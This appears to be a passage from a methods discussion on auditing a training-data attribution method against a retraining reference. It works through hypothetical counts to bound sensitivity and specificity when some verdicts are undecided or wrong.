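| How researchers chose the candidates | 50 pairs covering 10 behaviors, fixed before the audit, including random data and plausible wrong answers |
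| The reference | Retraining for every pair, with six runs per arm |
| What the method and the reference share | The method itself suggested four of the candidates, all of which proved to be causes |
| Verdicts | Cause, not a cause, or undecided |

The researchers call a candidate a cause only if the whole 95% interval for its effect is above 10 points, and a non-cause only if the whole interval is below 10. If rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, six runs per arm give an interval of about 6 points on either side of the estimate, so estimates between about 4 and 16 points remain undecided. Even this precision takes at least 300 retraining runs for the 50 pairs, which is realistic only for small models or short training stages.

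Suppose the results are:

| | Cause | Not a cause | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method names it | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Method does not name it | 3 | 20 | 6 |

Leaving out the undecided pairs gives a sensitivity of 12/15, or 80%, and a specificity of 20/24, or 83%. To find the lowest possible scores, the researchers count every undecided pair against the method, treating the five candidates it named as non-causes and the six it did not name as causes. Sensitivity falls to 12/21 and specificity to 20/29. To find the highest possible scores, they count every undecided pair in the method's favor and get 17/20 and 26/30.

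Settled verdicts can also be wrong. If the researchers think about one in 20 might be wrong, that is about two of the 39. They can work out which two errors would lower each score the most, and which two would raise it the most.

| What the researchers assume | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided pairs left out | 80% | 83% |
| Undecided pairs counted against or for the method | 57% to 85% | 69% to 87% |
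| The same, with up to two settled verdicts wrong | 52% to 94% | 65% to 93% |

These ranges hold whether or not the errors are independent, because they cover every way the two wrong verdicts could fall. But they depend on the number of wrong verdicts being two, a judgment that readers may dispute. The researchers should publish the counts so that readers can repeat the calculation with a different number. They should also report the score of 8/11, or 73%, that results from excluding the four candidates the method suggested.

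The ranges also leave out the uncertainty from testing so few pairs. Adding a 95% interval at each end widens the range for sensitivity to about 33% to 99%. A study of this size therefore cannot distinguish a mediocre method from an excellent one, and reporting only the 80% figure would have hidden this.

An uncertain reference might still show that one method is better than another. Suppose that a keyword search, applied to the same pairs, names five of the 12 causes that the method found, none of the three it missed, and no undecided candidates. However the researchers classify the undecided pairs, the method's sensitivity is at least 33 percentage points higher than the search's. They would also have to compare false alarms, since a method can find more causes by naming more candidates.
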